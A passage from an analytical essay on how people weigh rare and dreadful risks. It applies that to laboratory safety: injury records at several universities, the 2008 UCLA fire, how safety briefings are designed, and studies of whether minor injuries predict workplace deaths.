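Other experiments used unpleasant outcomes, which are closer to the concerns of safety work. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, people offered about the same amount whether the risk was high or a tenth as high. In a second experiment, people wanted no more money to accept a certain electric shock, painful but harmless, than to accept a 1 per cent chance of one. But in *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries with real shocks and weighted the probabilities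 similarly to people in earlier studies of money.

Even where people do neglect probability, fear may not be the cause. *Valuing Money and Things* offers a simpler explanation, which is that people can roughly multiply $50 by 1 per cent, but a kiss or a shock has no number to multiply. If so, people would be just as insensitive to the odds of winning a toaster. The experiments give reasonable support to the idea that people respond weakly to probability when the outcome isn't money, but less to the idea that dread is the reason.

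The best-known case outside the laboratory concerns air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sunstein described people who admitted that the risk of flying was tiny but still refused to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reasoned that some of them must have driven instead, and that driving is more dangerous. He compared fatal crashes in the following months with the average for the same months in earlier years. In 2006 he estimated that about 1,500 extra people had died on American roads within a year of the attacks, around six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes.

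That estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, and road deaths vary from year to year for many reasons. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the rise was mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that stress and impaired driving explained it better than a switch from planes to cars. In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied that driving and deaths had risen most where people had more highways and cars available, which fits the original explanation. Some people very probably died because they avoided flying, but nobody can identify them, and the figure of 1,500 is a rough estimate.

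### Being told about a risk and living with it

All these studies described a danger in words or asked people what they already believed. People also learn about risks by living with them, and experience can lead them to the opposite choice from a description. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

People choose differently in a simple gamble depending on how they learn the odds. In the description version, they read that they can have $3 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $4 and otherwise nothing. Most people take the $3, although the gamble is worth slightly more on average ($3.20). They choose as if the 20 per cent chance of getting nothing counted for more than 20 per cent. In the experience version, people aren't told the odds. They see two unmarked boxes on a screen and click on each as often as they like, at no cost, to see what it pays. Then they choose one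 box for a real payment. In an experiment by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004), most people who learned this way preferred the gamble, as if the bad outcome counted for less than its true chance.

When the choice involved losses, most people who read the odds preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing $4 to a certain loss of $3, while most of those who learned the odds by clicking preferred the certain loss. As with gains, the less likely outcome had more influence on people who read the odds than on those who learned them by clicking.

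Much of the gap comes from small samples, which mislead people in the same way as short accident records. If an outcome has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on each click, someone who clicks ten times has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it. People who never see the outcome can't give it any weight, because they don't know it exists.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined experiments of this type, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description, though the size of this gap depended on the kind of choice. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people's samples matched the true odds almost exactly. When people chose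 between a risky option and a safe one, there were signs that those who learned from experience also weighted probabilities differently.

Suppose a laboratory worker is told about a fatal explosion in a first-day briefing and then works for thirty years. Because the briefing is a description, the worker will probably give explosions more weight at first than their probability warrants. Each quiet day is then like another click on the box. If the invented university, with its one fatal explosion in 50 years, has 100 equally dangerous laboratories, a given laboratory would have an explosion about once in 5,000 years. More than 99 per cent of thirty-year careers in one laboratory would pass without one. Even if explosions were ten times as frequent, about 94 per cent would. Experience would lead almost everyone to believe that explosions don't happen, while cuts continued to occur. The experiments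 therefore imply that workers are most careful about explosions just after the briefing and become less careful over the years, possibly less careful than the risk warrants.

This prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The "rare" outcomes in these gambles can have a chance as high as 20 per cent, and the participants had either a description or experience, while the worker has both. The prediction does have some support from everyday life. Sunstein reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade.

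If the prediction is right, people can pay too much attention to disasters during a briefing and too little while working at the bench. Giving explosions more than their share of briefing time might partly offset the decline in attention after years without an accident, although a short reminder every few months would probably work better than one long talk. Sunstein similarly says in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of past cases that went wrong.

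### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic and Sunstein disagree about how much weight to give people's dread. Slovic argues that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do. A count of expected deaths leaves out whether people agreed to a risk, whether they can control it, who gets the benefits and whether one accident could destroy a whole community. People who care about these things may rate nuclear power as riskier than swimming without miscalculating.

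Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes care, with good reason, about values that experts overlook. But he rejects the idea that the public has a rival and superior form of rationality. Treating a 1 per cent chance of harm as nearly equal to a 99 per cent chance is a mistake whatever people value, and governments that act on it may spend a great deal for little or no gain. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), he and Richard Zeckhauser add that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate how much good a precaution will do.

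Slovic and Sunstein can both be right, because they mostly make different comparisons. Slovic compares different hazards with the same expected deaths. A safety committee could reasonably decide that ten deaths in one explosion are worse than ten separate deaths, and spend more to prevent the explosion. Sunstein compares the same hazard at different probabilities. If the committee learned that explosions were ten times rarer than it had thought, it should normally spend less on preventing them, however much it dreads them. Ranking nuclear power above swimming is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, while offering the same sum to remove two arsenic risks with very different probabilities is much stronger evidence.

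Sunstein makes two exceptions that narrow the dispute further. He thinks people may do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a danger. And in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argues that fear is itself a harm, so a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. A precaution that prevents few deaths could therefore be justified because it reassures people enough to fly again.

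### Students and safety professionals

It is hard to tell from these experiments how professional safety planners think, because many of the participants were students, who had no budget to divide and no accident records to look at. In the 1978 study, however, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, misjudged much the same pairs of causes of death as the students did. They chose the deadlier cause 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the students.

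Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that experts might be prone to the same biases when they rely on memory and common sense, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. There is also reason to expect planners to do better. Sunstein predicts that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they give up by neglecting it. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to pay or queue for a small reduction in the risk of an air disaster. A planner with a fixed budget constantly faces such trade-offs, because spending more on blast shields leaves less for gloves.

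The choice of dangers is another limitation. Lichtenstein and colleagues needed correct answers to compare with people's estimates, so they used causes of death with yearly statistics and left out any whose toll varied greatly from year to year. That rule excludes most hazards with a heavy tail. They suspected that the biases might be even stronger for dangers without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste, but their method couldn't test this.

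## Laboratory injury records and what safety briefings teach

Laboratory safety officers have no injury data as complete as the national death statistics that psychologists use to check people's judgments of danger. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found only one study that used proper epidemiological methods at several institutions. It covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, when students still pipetted by mouth. Newer evidence comes from single universities, official schemes for reporting infections, and lists of incidents that reached the news.

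### Injury forms at two universities

Simmons and colleagues counted 1,497 laboratory incidents at Iowa State University from 2001 to 2014, using forms that injured employees fill in for the human resources department. Laboratory incidents accounted for 18 per cent of all the forms from that period. The university averaged about 12 laboratory incidents a year for every 1,000 full-time posts. The forms cover only employees, so they would not include a student who cut a hand in a class.

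The forms understated animal injuries, because someone kicked by a cow might record the injury only as a bruise. The researchers could use the written descriptions to re-sort injuries by cause only for 2007 to 2014, because many earlier descriptions were as short as "Hurt right knee".

| Type of injury, 2007–2014 | Share as filed | Share after re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Animal injuries | 16.1% | 26.1% |
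| Cuts and punctures | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| Bruises | 12.0% | 8.4% |

The re-reading turned up 208 animal injuries, only 109 of which people had filed as animal injuries. Cattle, cats and dogs caused more than half of the 208. Iowa State has a veterinary college, and a university without a veterinary college would have a different ranking. Injuries also varied by job, so a briefing based on the university's average would not suit either graduate assistants or other student employees very well. Among graduate assistants, cuts made up 30 per cent of injuries and chemicals caused 24 per cent. Among other student employees, animals caused 30 per cent and chemicals only 8 per cent.

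*A retrospective analysis of compensable injuries in university research laboratories* (Gosavi, Schaufele and Blayney, 2019) covers injuries at Northwestern University between 2010 and 2017 that qualified for workers' compensation. Cuts and punctures made up 32 per cent and chemical exposures 19 per cent. Needle-sticks, animal bites and contact with blood or other body fluids made up another 25 per cent. The researchers used the cost of an injury as a stand-in for its severity.

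Lost working days give a better idea of the harm. According to *Hand Safety* (2024), a Northwestern University staff newsletter, 370 hand injuries across the whole university in ten years led to more than 1,000 lost days and nearly 3,000 days of restricted work. That is about three lost days per injury, or 100 a year for the university.

Northwestern's categories seem as unstable as Iowa State's. Northwestern University's *Hand Injuries* (2018) attributes 26 per cent of hand injuries to cuts, punctures and scrapes, while the 2024 newsletter attributes 53 per cent to cuts and punctures, and the real share is unlikely to have doubled.

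### Infections

Canadian law requires every licensed facility that works with disease-causing microbes above the lowest risk group to report exposures. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) analysed these reports for 2016 to 2024. The incidents affected 1,058 people, of whom 36 (3.4 per cent) had a confirmed or suspected infection. The exposures were negligible or minor for 863 people and major for three.

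Inhalation was the most common route of exposure but led to few infections. Six of the 663 people who may have inhaled a microbe or toxin became infected, or about 1 per cent, compared with seven of the 12 who swallowed one. Part of this difference probably comes from how people notice exposures. A technician who opens a dish of dangerous bacteria on an ordinary bench can report it the same day, but someone who swallows a few bacteria may learn of it only by falling ill. The route was never identified for 11 of the 36 infected people. The scheme also doesn't record how many people work in each facility, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate per worker.

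A systematic review of reports from 2000 to 2024 found 712 laboratory-acquired infections. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. About one in 40 infections in these two settings was fatal, but the true proportion is probably lower, because doctors have more reason to write up a death than a mild infection.

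The review must also have missed most infections. It found about 28 a year worldwide, only seven times Canada's four, although Canada has about one two-hundredth of the world's population. The Canadian figure includes suspected cases, but that could not explain why the ratio is so small.

An infection can also put people outside the laboratory at risk. Tran and colleagues mention an American researcher who died of plague in 2009 after a laboratory exposure. Ninety-two other people, most from outside the laboratory, took antibiotics as a precaution. These records provide little evidence about the worst case, a pandemic started by a laboratory escape.

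Even a laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens mostly records small mishaps. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) includes entries from the university's high-containment laboratory. In April and May, one employee cut a finger between a monkey's cage and a wall, and another was bitten during training by a mouse that carried no hazardous agent. A glove on a protective suit also tore, but no one was exposed. The tear did less harm than the bite but could have done far more, because the glove separates the worker from the pathogen. The university's first-quarter 2025 log also includes an undergraduate who touched their face with a contaminated glove.

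### How collection shapes a record

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Laboratory Incidents January 2001–July 2018* gives a different picture because it depends on news reports and calls to an emergency centre. It lists 261 chemical incidents with 10 deaths. Iowa State does not appear, and Northwestern appears three times. Since the list covers only chemical incidents, it leaves out Michele Dufault, a Yale student who died in 2011 when a lathe caught her hair. But it includes demonstrations at two churches, and four of the ten deaths happened at T2 Laboratories, a Florida company that was manufacturing a petrol additive.

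The yearly counts are very uneven:

| Period | Incidents listed | Average per year | Incidents with no deaths or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 2006–2008 | 121 | 40 | 59 |
| 2009–2010 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2011–2012 | 62 | 31 | 10 |
| 2013–2018 | 59 | 11 | 3 |

The count fell from 38 in 2008 to 5 in both 2009 and 2010, then rose to 37 in 2011. Safety in American laboratories can't have changed that much in three years, so the board's way of finding incidents must have changed. Nearly half of the incidents listed for 2006 to 2008 hurt nobody, compared with 3 of the 59 from 2013 onwards, so the board was apparently picking up harmless incidents in the earlier years and missing them later. According to Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, the board's chairman announced after the Texas Tech explosion of January 2010 that the board would start studying campus incidents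 systematically, which may explain the rise in 2011.

Without a national count, unreliable comparisons can circulate for years. Undark originally reported that researchers were 11 times as likely to be injured in an academic laboratory as in an industrial one. It removed the figure after learning that the comparison was between all injuries at universities, including those of groundskeepers and kitchen staff, and all injuries at Dow Chemical. In *The price of a lab accident*, Buntz (2026) credits the Chemical Safety Board with a similar claim, that accidents are ten to fifty times more frequent in academic laboratories than in the chemical industry.

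### Injuries that nobody reports

In the surveys Ménard and Trant reviewed, between 25 and 38 per cent of laboratory staff had been in an accident they never reported to a supervisor. These are shares of people, so we can't use them to work out what share of injuries went unreported.

Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025), in *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, asked 53 workers at a Brazilian institute about their accidents and looked for each one in the official records for 2014 to 2019. Of the 29 accidents, 13 (45 per cent) were missing from the records, though the workers thought they had left only 11 unreported. The missing accidents included all five scratches and two of the four bites. Of the 14 workers who gave a reason for not reporting, eight said the accident was minor. The sample was small, and the workers were volunteers.

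If Iowa State's employees failed to report the same proportion of laboratory incidents, the true number there would be about 2,700 instead of 1,497. Total harm would rise much less, because the unreported injuries would mostly be scratches and other small wounds.

Reports can also multiply when reporting becomes easier, without a matching rise in danger. Simmons and colleagues cite a children's hospital in Denver whose anaesthesia department introduced a system for reporting near misses. Reported incidents rose from 4 to 150 over three months.

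Serious injuries can go unreported too. In November 2007, a graduate student working as a paid researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) splashed ethanol on his clothes, and a Bunsen burner set it alight. He had no protective coat, and his polyester shirt melted. He spent a week in hospital, but the university did not tell California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA. Almost two years later, after a similar fire had killed someone, an investigator found the case in UCLA's files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*.

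### The UCLA fire

Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji was 23 when she joined the laboratory of the UCLA chemist Patrick Harran as a research assistant in October 2008, five months after finishing her chemistry degree. In *Learning From UCLA*, Kemsley (2009) pieced together what happened from Sangji's notebook and official reports.

On 29 December, during the winter break, Sangji was repeating a reaction from October at three times the scale. She needed about 160 millilitres of tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air, and was drawing it up about 50 millilitres at a time with a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. The plunger came out of the barrel and the liquid ignited. She also knocked over an open flask of hexane, a flammable solvent. She was wearing gloves but no lab coat, and her synthetic sweater caught fire.

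A postdoctoral researcher wrapped a lab coat around the injured woman until the coat began to burn, then poured water on her from a sink. The laboratory had an emergency shower, but nobody put her under it until medical staff arrived. She had burns over nearly half her body and died 18 days later.

Nobody knows exactly why the plunger came out, but her method differed from the manufacturer's instructions in several ways. They called for a needle one to two feet long, and hers was an inch and a half. The manufacturer also recommended a syringe that could hold twice the amount to be drawn. For more than 50 millilitres, it advised using gas pressure to push the liquid through a double-ended needle. Harran said that a postdoctoral researcher had trained her. According to Ménard and Trant, that researcher recalled giving at most some general guidance and did not believe he had ever read the manufacturer's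 instructions.

A university inspector who visited the laboratory on 30 October had already found people working without protective clothing. Harran asked to postpone the follow-up meeting until his group moved to its permanent rooms, and the safety officer agreed. The group moved in January, after the fire. Sangji had started too late for that term's general safety class and would have taken the next one in January.

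Besides the 2007 burn, Ménard and Trant mention another unreported injury at UCLA in the 14 months before Sangji's death. The two incidents caused burns and facial cuts to students without proper protective equipment. A former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division told the Los Angeles Times that a report might have led to better training and supervision, though no one can know whether it would have saved Sangji.

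Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 in 2009 for failures in training and protective clothing and for not correcting known hazards. A second Cal/OSHA investigator, looking into possible crimes, was much harsher and concluded that proper training and clothing would have prevented the death (Los Angeles Times, *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*, 2012). UCLA strongly disagreed, saying that Sangji was a trained chemist who had chosen not to wear the protective gear available to her.

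In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, with felonies, in what was thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. They dropped the charges against the Regents in July 2012, when the board accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promised safety measures and agreed to fund a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name (Los Angeles Times, *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death*, 2012). The agreement bound every chemistry and biochemistry department in the University of California, as UC San Diego tells its staff in *UC Settlement*.

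Harran never stood trial. In 2014 he agreed to do 800 hours of community service, teach summer chemistry courses and pay $10,000 to a burn centre. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that a judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections. The university spent nearly $4.5 million on legal fees, according to The Scientist's *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*. Buntz puts its later spending on laboratory safety at more than $20 million.

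### What changed at UCLA

Before the fire, UCLA's safety office taught its general class once a term, and professors were responsible for training in the techniques their own groups used. By the summer of 2009, the office was teaching the class every month, and new researchers could not get keys to their laboratories until they had taken it. The university bought flame-resistant lab coats. The Daily Bruin (2012) reported that the chemistry department later banned synthetic clothing underneath them.

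Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014) report in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* that UCLA also had a team inspect more than 300 chemistry laboratories, storerooms and workshops within a month of the fire. In eleven laboratories, cabinets for water-reactive chemicals had stood directly under the emergency showers for over a decade. UCLA then required everyone working in a laboratory, including visitors and high-school students, to take the safety class and a yearly refresher. It carried out more than four times as many inspections in 2012 as in 2007.

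In 2010 inspectors also began making unannounced visits to check protective clothing, and within a year they found far fewer people breaking the rules. This is good evidence that behaviour changed, although Gibson and colleagues all worked for UCLA and were partly assessing its programme. The inspection results don't show whether injuries fell. It's also difficult to credit the training, since new coats, stricter rules and surprise inspections came in at around the same time.

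The response to this disaster probably also reduced some common injuries. A lab coat protects against a small splash of acid as well as a fatal fire, and a clear path to the shower helps with both.

### What safety briefings cover

OSHA's laboratory standard requires American employers to train laboratory staff when they start working with hazardous chemicals. The training must cover how to detect a release, what harm the chemicals can do, and how staff can protect themselves. The employer decides how often to repeat it. The standard covers only chemicals, so it doesn't require training on animal bites or ordinary cuts, the two largest groups of injuries at Iowa State.

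UCLA's compulsory class follows a similar pattern. Gibson and colleagues list its topics as recognising and controlling hazards, protective equipment, chemical safety, data sheets, waste disposal and fire precautions. Most of these concern everyday practice, and training in any of them could prevent a small injury or a large one. Judging by these topics, the class is not mainly about disasters.

Safety material, by contrast, often tells stories about disasters. *Are you familiar with the hazards and controls in your lab?*, a notice to staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, focuses on the three accidents in the Chemical Safety Board's film, including the UCLA fire, and urges everyone in a chemical laboratory to watch the film. Presentations by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2013) and UCLA (2019) also use the UCLA case. Harran's 2014 agreement, which UCLA announced,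 required him to speak to new students about laboratory safety.

No study appears to have measured how much of laboratory safety training concerns disasters. The film's timings and the examples above show that some material dwells on them, but universities are more likely to publish a presentation about a famous fire than a supervisor's five-minute talk about scalpels, and much of the training is never written down. Ménard and Trant found no research on how professors train their own groups. Before the fire, people at UCLA were supposed to learn to handle dangerous chemicals through this training.

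Many researchers get little or no safety training. Simmons and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only 59 per cent of respondents agreed that they had received safety training on the specific hazards they worked with. Ménard and Trant cite another in which only 26 per cent of academic researchers were trained within 30 days of starting experiments. For researchers who lack training, receiving any before they start work matters more than how it balances explosions against cuts.

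### Programmes aimed at common injuries

Some universities have used their injury records to choose what to teach. In autumn 2017, after Gosavi and colleagues' study, Northwestern started a programme to prevent hand injuries. Its newsletters tell staff to wear the right gloves for each task, throw out defective tools and keep their hands away from moving parts. The researchers planned to measure the effect over time, but they don't seem to have published a result.

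The newsletters' own figures don't settle the question. They report 119 hand injuries among employees for 2016 to 2018, about 40 a year, and 370 over ten years, or 37 a year. The periods overlap, and the longer one includes the pandemic, when many people worked from home.

Iowa State's safety staff decided to look for broken glass and unprotected blades during inspections. Glass caused 23 per cent of cuts there, and about three-quarters of those happened when glassware broke during work. The staff therefore encouraged people to check glassware for cracks before using it and considered helping to pay for replacements. Laboratory injuries per employee fell between 2001 and 2014, but these measures can't explain the fall because they resulted from a study of data from those same years.

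Smaller projects have reported encouraging results. Simmons and colleagues describe a class at Butler University in which instructors used a fluorescent dye to show students how contamination had spread to their hands and benches. Afterwards every student wore protective equipment. Simmons and colleagues also mention that PIKA International's incident rate fell from 3.62 to 0.817 after it began recording near misses. Its reportable incidents fell from four to one in a year, which could easily be luck.

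The evidence on safety training is weak overall. Ménard and Trant found that most studies had no control group, tested several measures at once, and came from the people who ran the programme. None showed that training reduced accidents. One study of training sessions found that students reported better knowledge and attitudes afterwards but behaved no more safely. These problems apply to both programmes about cuts and briefings about disasters.

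### Should briefings concentrate on disasters?

The main argument for teaching about disasters is that staff can't learn about them from experience. Ménard and Trant quote a safety specialist who pointed out that a few thousand hours of personal experience mean little when fatal accidents happen a few times in hundreds of millions of hours. Thea Ekins-Coward, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, prepared the same mixture of gases each day for six uneventful months. In March 2016 the tank holding the mixture exploded and she lost part of her arm. Investigators blamed static electricity and the fact that nobody had grounded the tank. As the description–experience gap would suggest, she hadn't learned from experience about a danger that a briefing could have warned her of.

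Cuts, by contrast, regularly remind people to be careful. Many also have causes that a talk can't fix, such as cracked glassware, so spending money on replacements may prevent more cuts than spending extra time on training. And when a rare accident happens, preparation can limit the harm. After an explosion and fire destroyed a laboratory at Ohio State University, a review concluded that training had helped prevent serious injuries.

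The argument against using disaster stories in safety briefings is that they may not teach the skills that prevent disasters. A film about a fatal fire might have persuaded Sangji to wear a lab coat and reminded her colleague of the shower, but it would not have taught her which needle to use. To learn that, she needed to practise beside someone who knew the procedure. People who never handle such chemicals would gain even less from the details, which would also take time away from teaching about bites and needle injuries.

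Many accounts of the UCLA fire focused on Sangji's failure to use the safety shower, although the two researchers who came to help didn't think of it either. Ménard and Trant argue that blaming victims in this way makes people see investigations as punishment and report fewer accidents. They also worry that many undergraduates see safety training as a bureaucratic nuisance, because it comes without context and the risks in their classes are small.

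The choice depends partly on how much harm each kind of accident does, and the records allow a rough estimate. Hand injuries at Northwestern caused about 100 lost days a year. If 18 per cent of them happened in laboratories, the same share as for all injuries at Iowa State, laboratory hand injuries would account for about 18 of those days.

At least three people died after accidents in American university laboratories between 2001 and 2016: Sangji, Dufault and a University of Chicago professor who probably caught a fatal infection at work. All three were at one of the roughly 130 American universities that do the most research. That is about one death per university every 700 years. If a death counts as 6,000 lost days, as in the example of the invented university, each university's expected loss from deaths is about 9 days a year, half the loss from hand injuries.

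By these figures, a typical real university would have a fatal explosion far less often than the invented university's once every 50 years. But the estimate leaves out accidents that maimed people, such as those in Texas and Hawaii, and it rests on only three deaths, so one large accident could reverse the result. In 2007 an explosion at a university in Río Cuarto, Argentina, killed six people. If an accident of that size had happened in the United States during the same 16 years, the expected loss from deaths would be about 26 days a year, more than from hand injuries.

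Neither kind of harm clearly outweighs the other across ordinary laboratories, so these figures don't justify giving most of a general briefing to disasters. They could still justify spending a few minutes on disasters to teach everyone to wear a coat, find the shower and ask for help before scaling up a reaction. Detailed training on rare accidents makes more sense for the people who could cause one. UCLA now has the information to target training this way, because each laboratory must record its hazards every year. The university puts groups that use chemicals like tert-butyllithium in its highest hazard category and inspects them twice a year instead of once.

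## Studies of whether minor injuries predict deaths and disasters

A safety officer who weighs briefings about cuts against briefings about explosions assumes that the two need different remedies. If small injuries and disasters have the same causes, such as poor supervision or badly kept equipment, the officer can reduce both together, and could use a long record of minor injuries to judge how likely a disaster is before one happens. If the causes differ, a falling injury rate may reassure people whose chance of dying at work hasn't changed. Safety specialists have argued since the 1930s about whether the causes are the same.

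### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurance company Travelers, estimated in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He based the estimate on accident reports from insurance files and employers' records. Later accounts put the number of reports at either about 50,000 or more than 75,000. Safety trainers usually draw the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

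Heinrich's own claim was narrower than the version that became famous. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who rejects the ratio, quotes a later edition of Heinrich's book in *Serious Injury Prevention* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2005). The passage describes 330 accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". That could mean one worker slipping 330 times on the same wet step, but not that 29 cut fingers in the packing room lead to an explosion in the boiler house. However, Heinrich also concluded that minor injuries hold the more valuable clues to the causes of accidents, and many employers took this to mean that reducing minor injuries of any kind would reduce deaths.

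In the 1960s, Frank Bird produced a new triangle from 1.7 million accident reports by almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original files no longer exist. It is also unclear what he counted as a major or minor injury, and he revised his conclusions about the ratio between editions without explaining why. His least believable figure is that 300 of the 330 accidents caused no injury, because employers in the 1920s had little reason to file a report when nobody was hurt. Bird's 600 near misses have a similar weakness, since the number recorded depends on how easy near misses are to report, as the Denver children's hospital found.

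Later counts gave very different ratios. For each death, British data from the mid-1990s showed 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries that kept people off work for three days or more, and 2,754 minor injuries. A 1991 study of confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. This low ratio makes sense because someone who enters a tank without enough oxygen is unlikely to escape with only a minor injury. An industry's ratio therefore depends on its mix of hazards.

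### Ratios and causes

Every industry that has had a death has a ratio of minor injuries to deaths, but the ratio alone doesn't show that reducing minor injuries will reduce deaths.

Suppose a building firm has 300 minor injuries a year, 270 from hand tools and 30 from falls, and a fall kills someone once every five years. That is 1,500 minor injuries per death. The firm buys better gloves, which prevent two-thirds of the tool injuries. Its minor injuries drop by 60 per cent, to 120 a year, but falls are as common as before and still kill someone every five years, so there are now 600 minor injuries per death. Guard rails that halved the number of falls would have reduced minor injuries by only 5 per cent, but would probably have halved deaths.

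American figures suggest that something similar happened nationally. The recordable injury rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, yet 5,190 people died at work in 2016, the most in eight years. Comparing a rate with a count is slightly unfair, because deaths usually rise with the number of workers. Manuele reports that the death rate fell by 14 per cent between 1992 and 2002, from 4.2 to 3.6 per 100,000 workers. The rate of all injuries and illnesses halved between 1973 and 2001, while the rate of cases serious enough to cause lost working days fell by only 18 per cent.

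Deaths are also concentrated among particular groups of workers. Manuele cites figures from the American car workers' union showing that electricians, millwrights and other skilled trades made up about 20 per cent of members but 41 per cent of deaths over twenty years. Their death rate was nearly three times that of other members. They mostly did non-routine work and were exposed to sources of high energy, so a safety programme designed for the production line could miss the workers most likely to die.

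However, national trends can't settle whether minor injuries predict deaths, because jobs moved between industries during those decades and employers may have become less willing to record small injuries. Testing the claim requires data on injuries and deaths from the same workplaces.

### Ten construction companies

The trade magazine ENR reports that the gap between injuries and deaths in construction prompted one such test. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined the recordable injury rate, which American companies call TRIR. Ten construction organisations gave them 15 years of monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked. For each organisation, the researchers fitted a model to past injury rates and checked how well it predicted later rates.

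They concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the injury rate was random. Past rates reasonably predicted future ones only with at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and inferred that injuries and deaths have different causes.

That inference is much weaker than the finding about randomness, because the records probably include so few deaths that the researchers could easily have missed a real but moderate link. The paper doesn't say how many deaths there were, but the hours worked allow a rough estimate. Hallowell and colleagues give the total as 3.26 trillion hours, which would take about 109 million people working full time for 15 years, far more than ten companies could employ. If the true figure is 3.26 billion hours, the companies employed about 109,000 people. At the American average of 3.6 deaths per 100,000 workers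 a year, they would have had about 59 deaths, spread over 1,800 monthly records. Construction is more dangerous than the average job, but even with three times as many deaths, at least nine in ten of the records would show none.

### A site that expects four injuries

Chance has a large effect on injury rates when the numbers are small. Suppose a site has 200 full-time workers and averages four recordable injuries a year, a rate of 2.0 per 100 workers. If injuries happen independently and the risk stays the same, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly N injuries is λ^N × e^(−λ) / N!, where λ is the expected number, here 4, and e is about 2.718. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) give this formula in a journal version of the paper with the same title.

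| Injuries in the year | Chance | Recordable injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 1–2 | 22% | 0.5–1.0 |
| 3–5 | 55% | 1.5–2.5 |
| 6–8 | 19% | 3.0–4.0 |
| 9 or more | 2% | 4.5 or more |

In 96 per cent of years, the site would have between one and eight injuries, so its rate could go from 0.5 to 4.0 with no change in safety. Of two equally safe sites like this, one would record at least twice as many injuries as the other in about 44 per cent of years. A client who hired a contractor for having the lower rate, or a company that paid a site manager a bonus for it, would often be rewarding luck.

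Real improvements are also hard to see. If new equipment halved the true risk, the site would still have four or more injuries in one year out of seven. If injuries come in clusters, because several happen in a badly run week, the count will vary even more than in the table.

Even if injuries and deaths had exactly the same causes, one year's injuries would be a poor guide to a site's underlying danger. Deaths are a far worse guide, since at the average American rate a site of this size would have one about every 140 years. A study of whether injuries predict deaths therefore needs thousands of sites.

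### More than 27,000 mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used the records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. American mines must report their accidents to a federal regulator, and each mine keeps the same identification number from year to year. Only 574 of the mines had any deaths that counted in the analysis.

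The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each extra incident of that kind was associated with 10 per cent higher odds of a death the following year.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
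| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each of the four kinds of incident predicted deaths on its own. But large mines have more incidents of every kind and more deaths, so mine size explained much of this link. After adjustment for size, the two ordinary kinds of injury no longer clearly predicted deaths, while disabling injuries and events without injury still did.

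Harmless events predict deaths better than injuries do, probably because of what mines have to report. Mines must report unplanned roof falls, fires and explosions even if no one is hurt. About three-quarters of the 22,140 harmless events were falls from a mine's roof or working face, many of which could easily have killed someone standing underneath.

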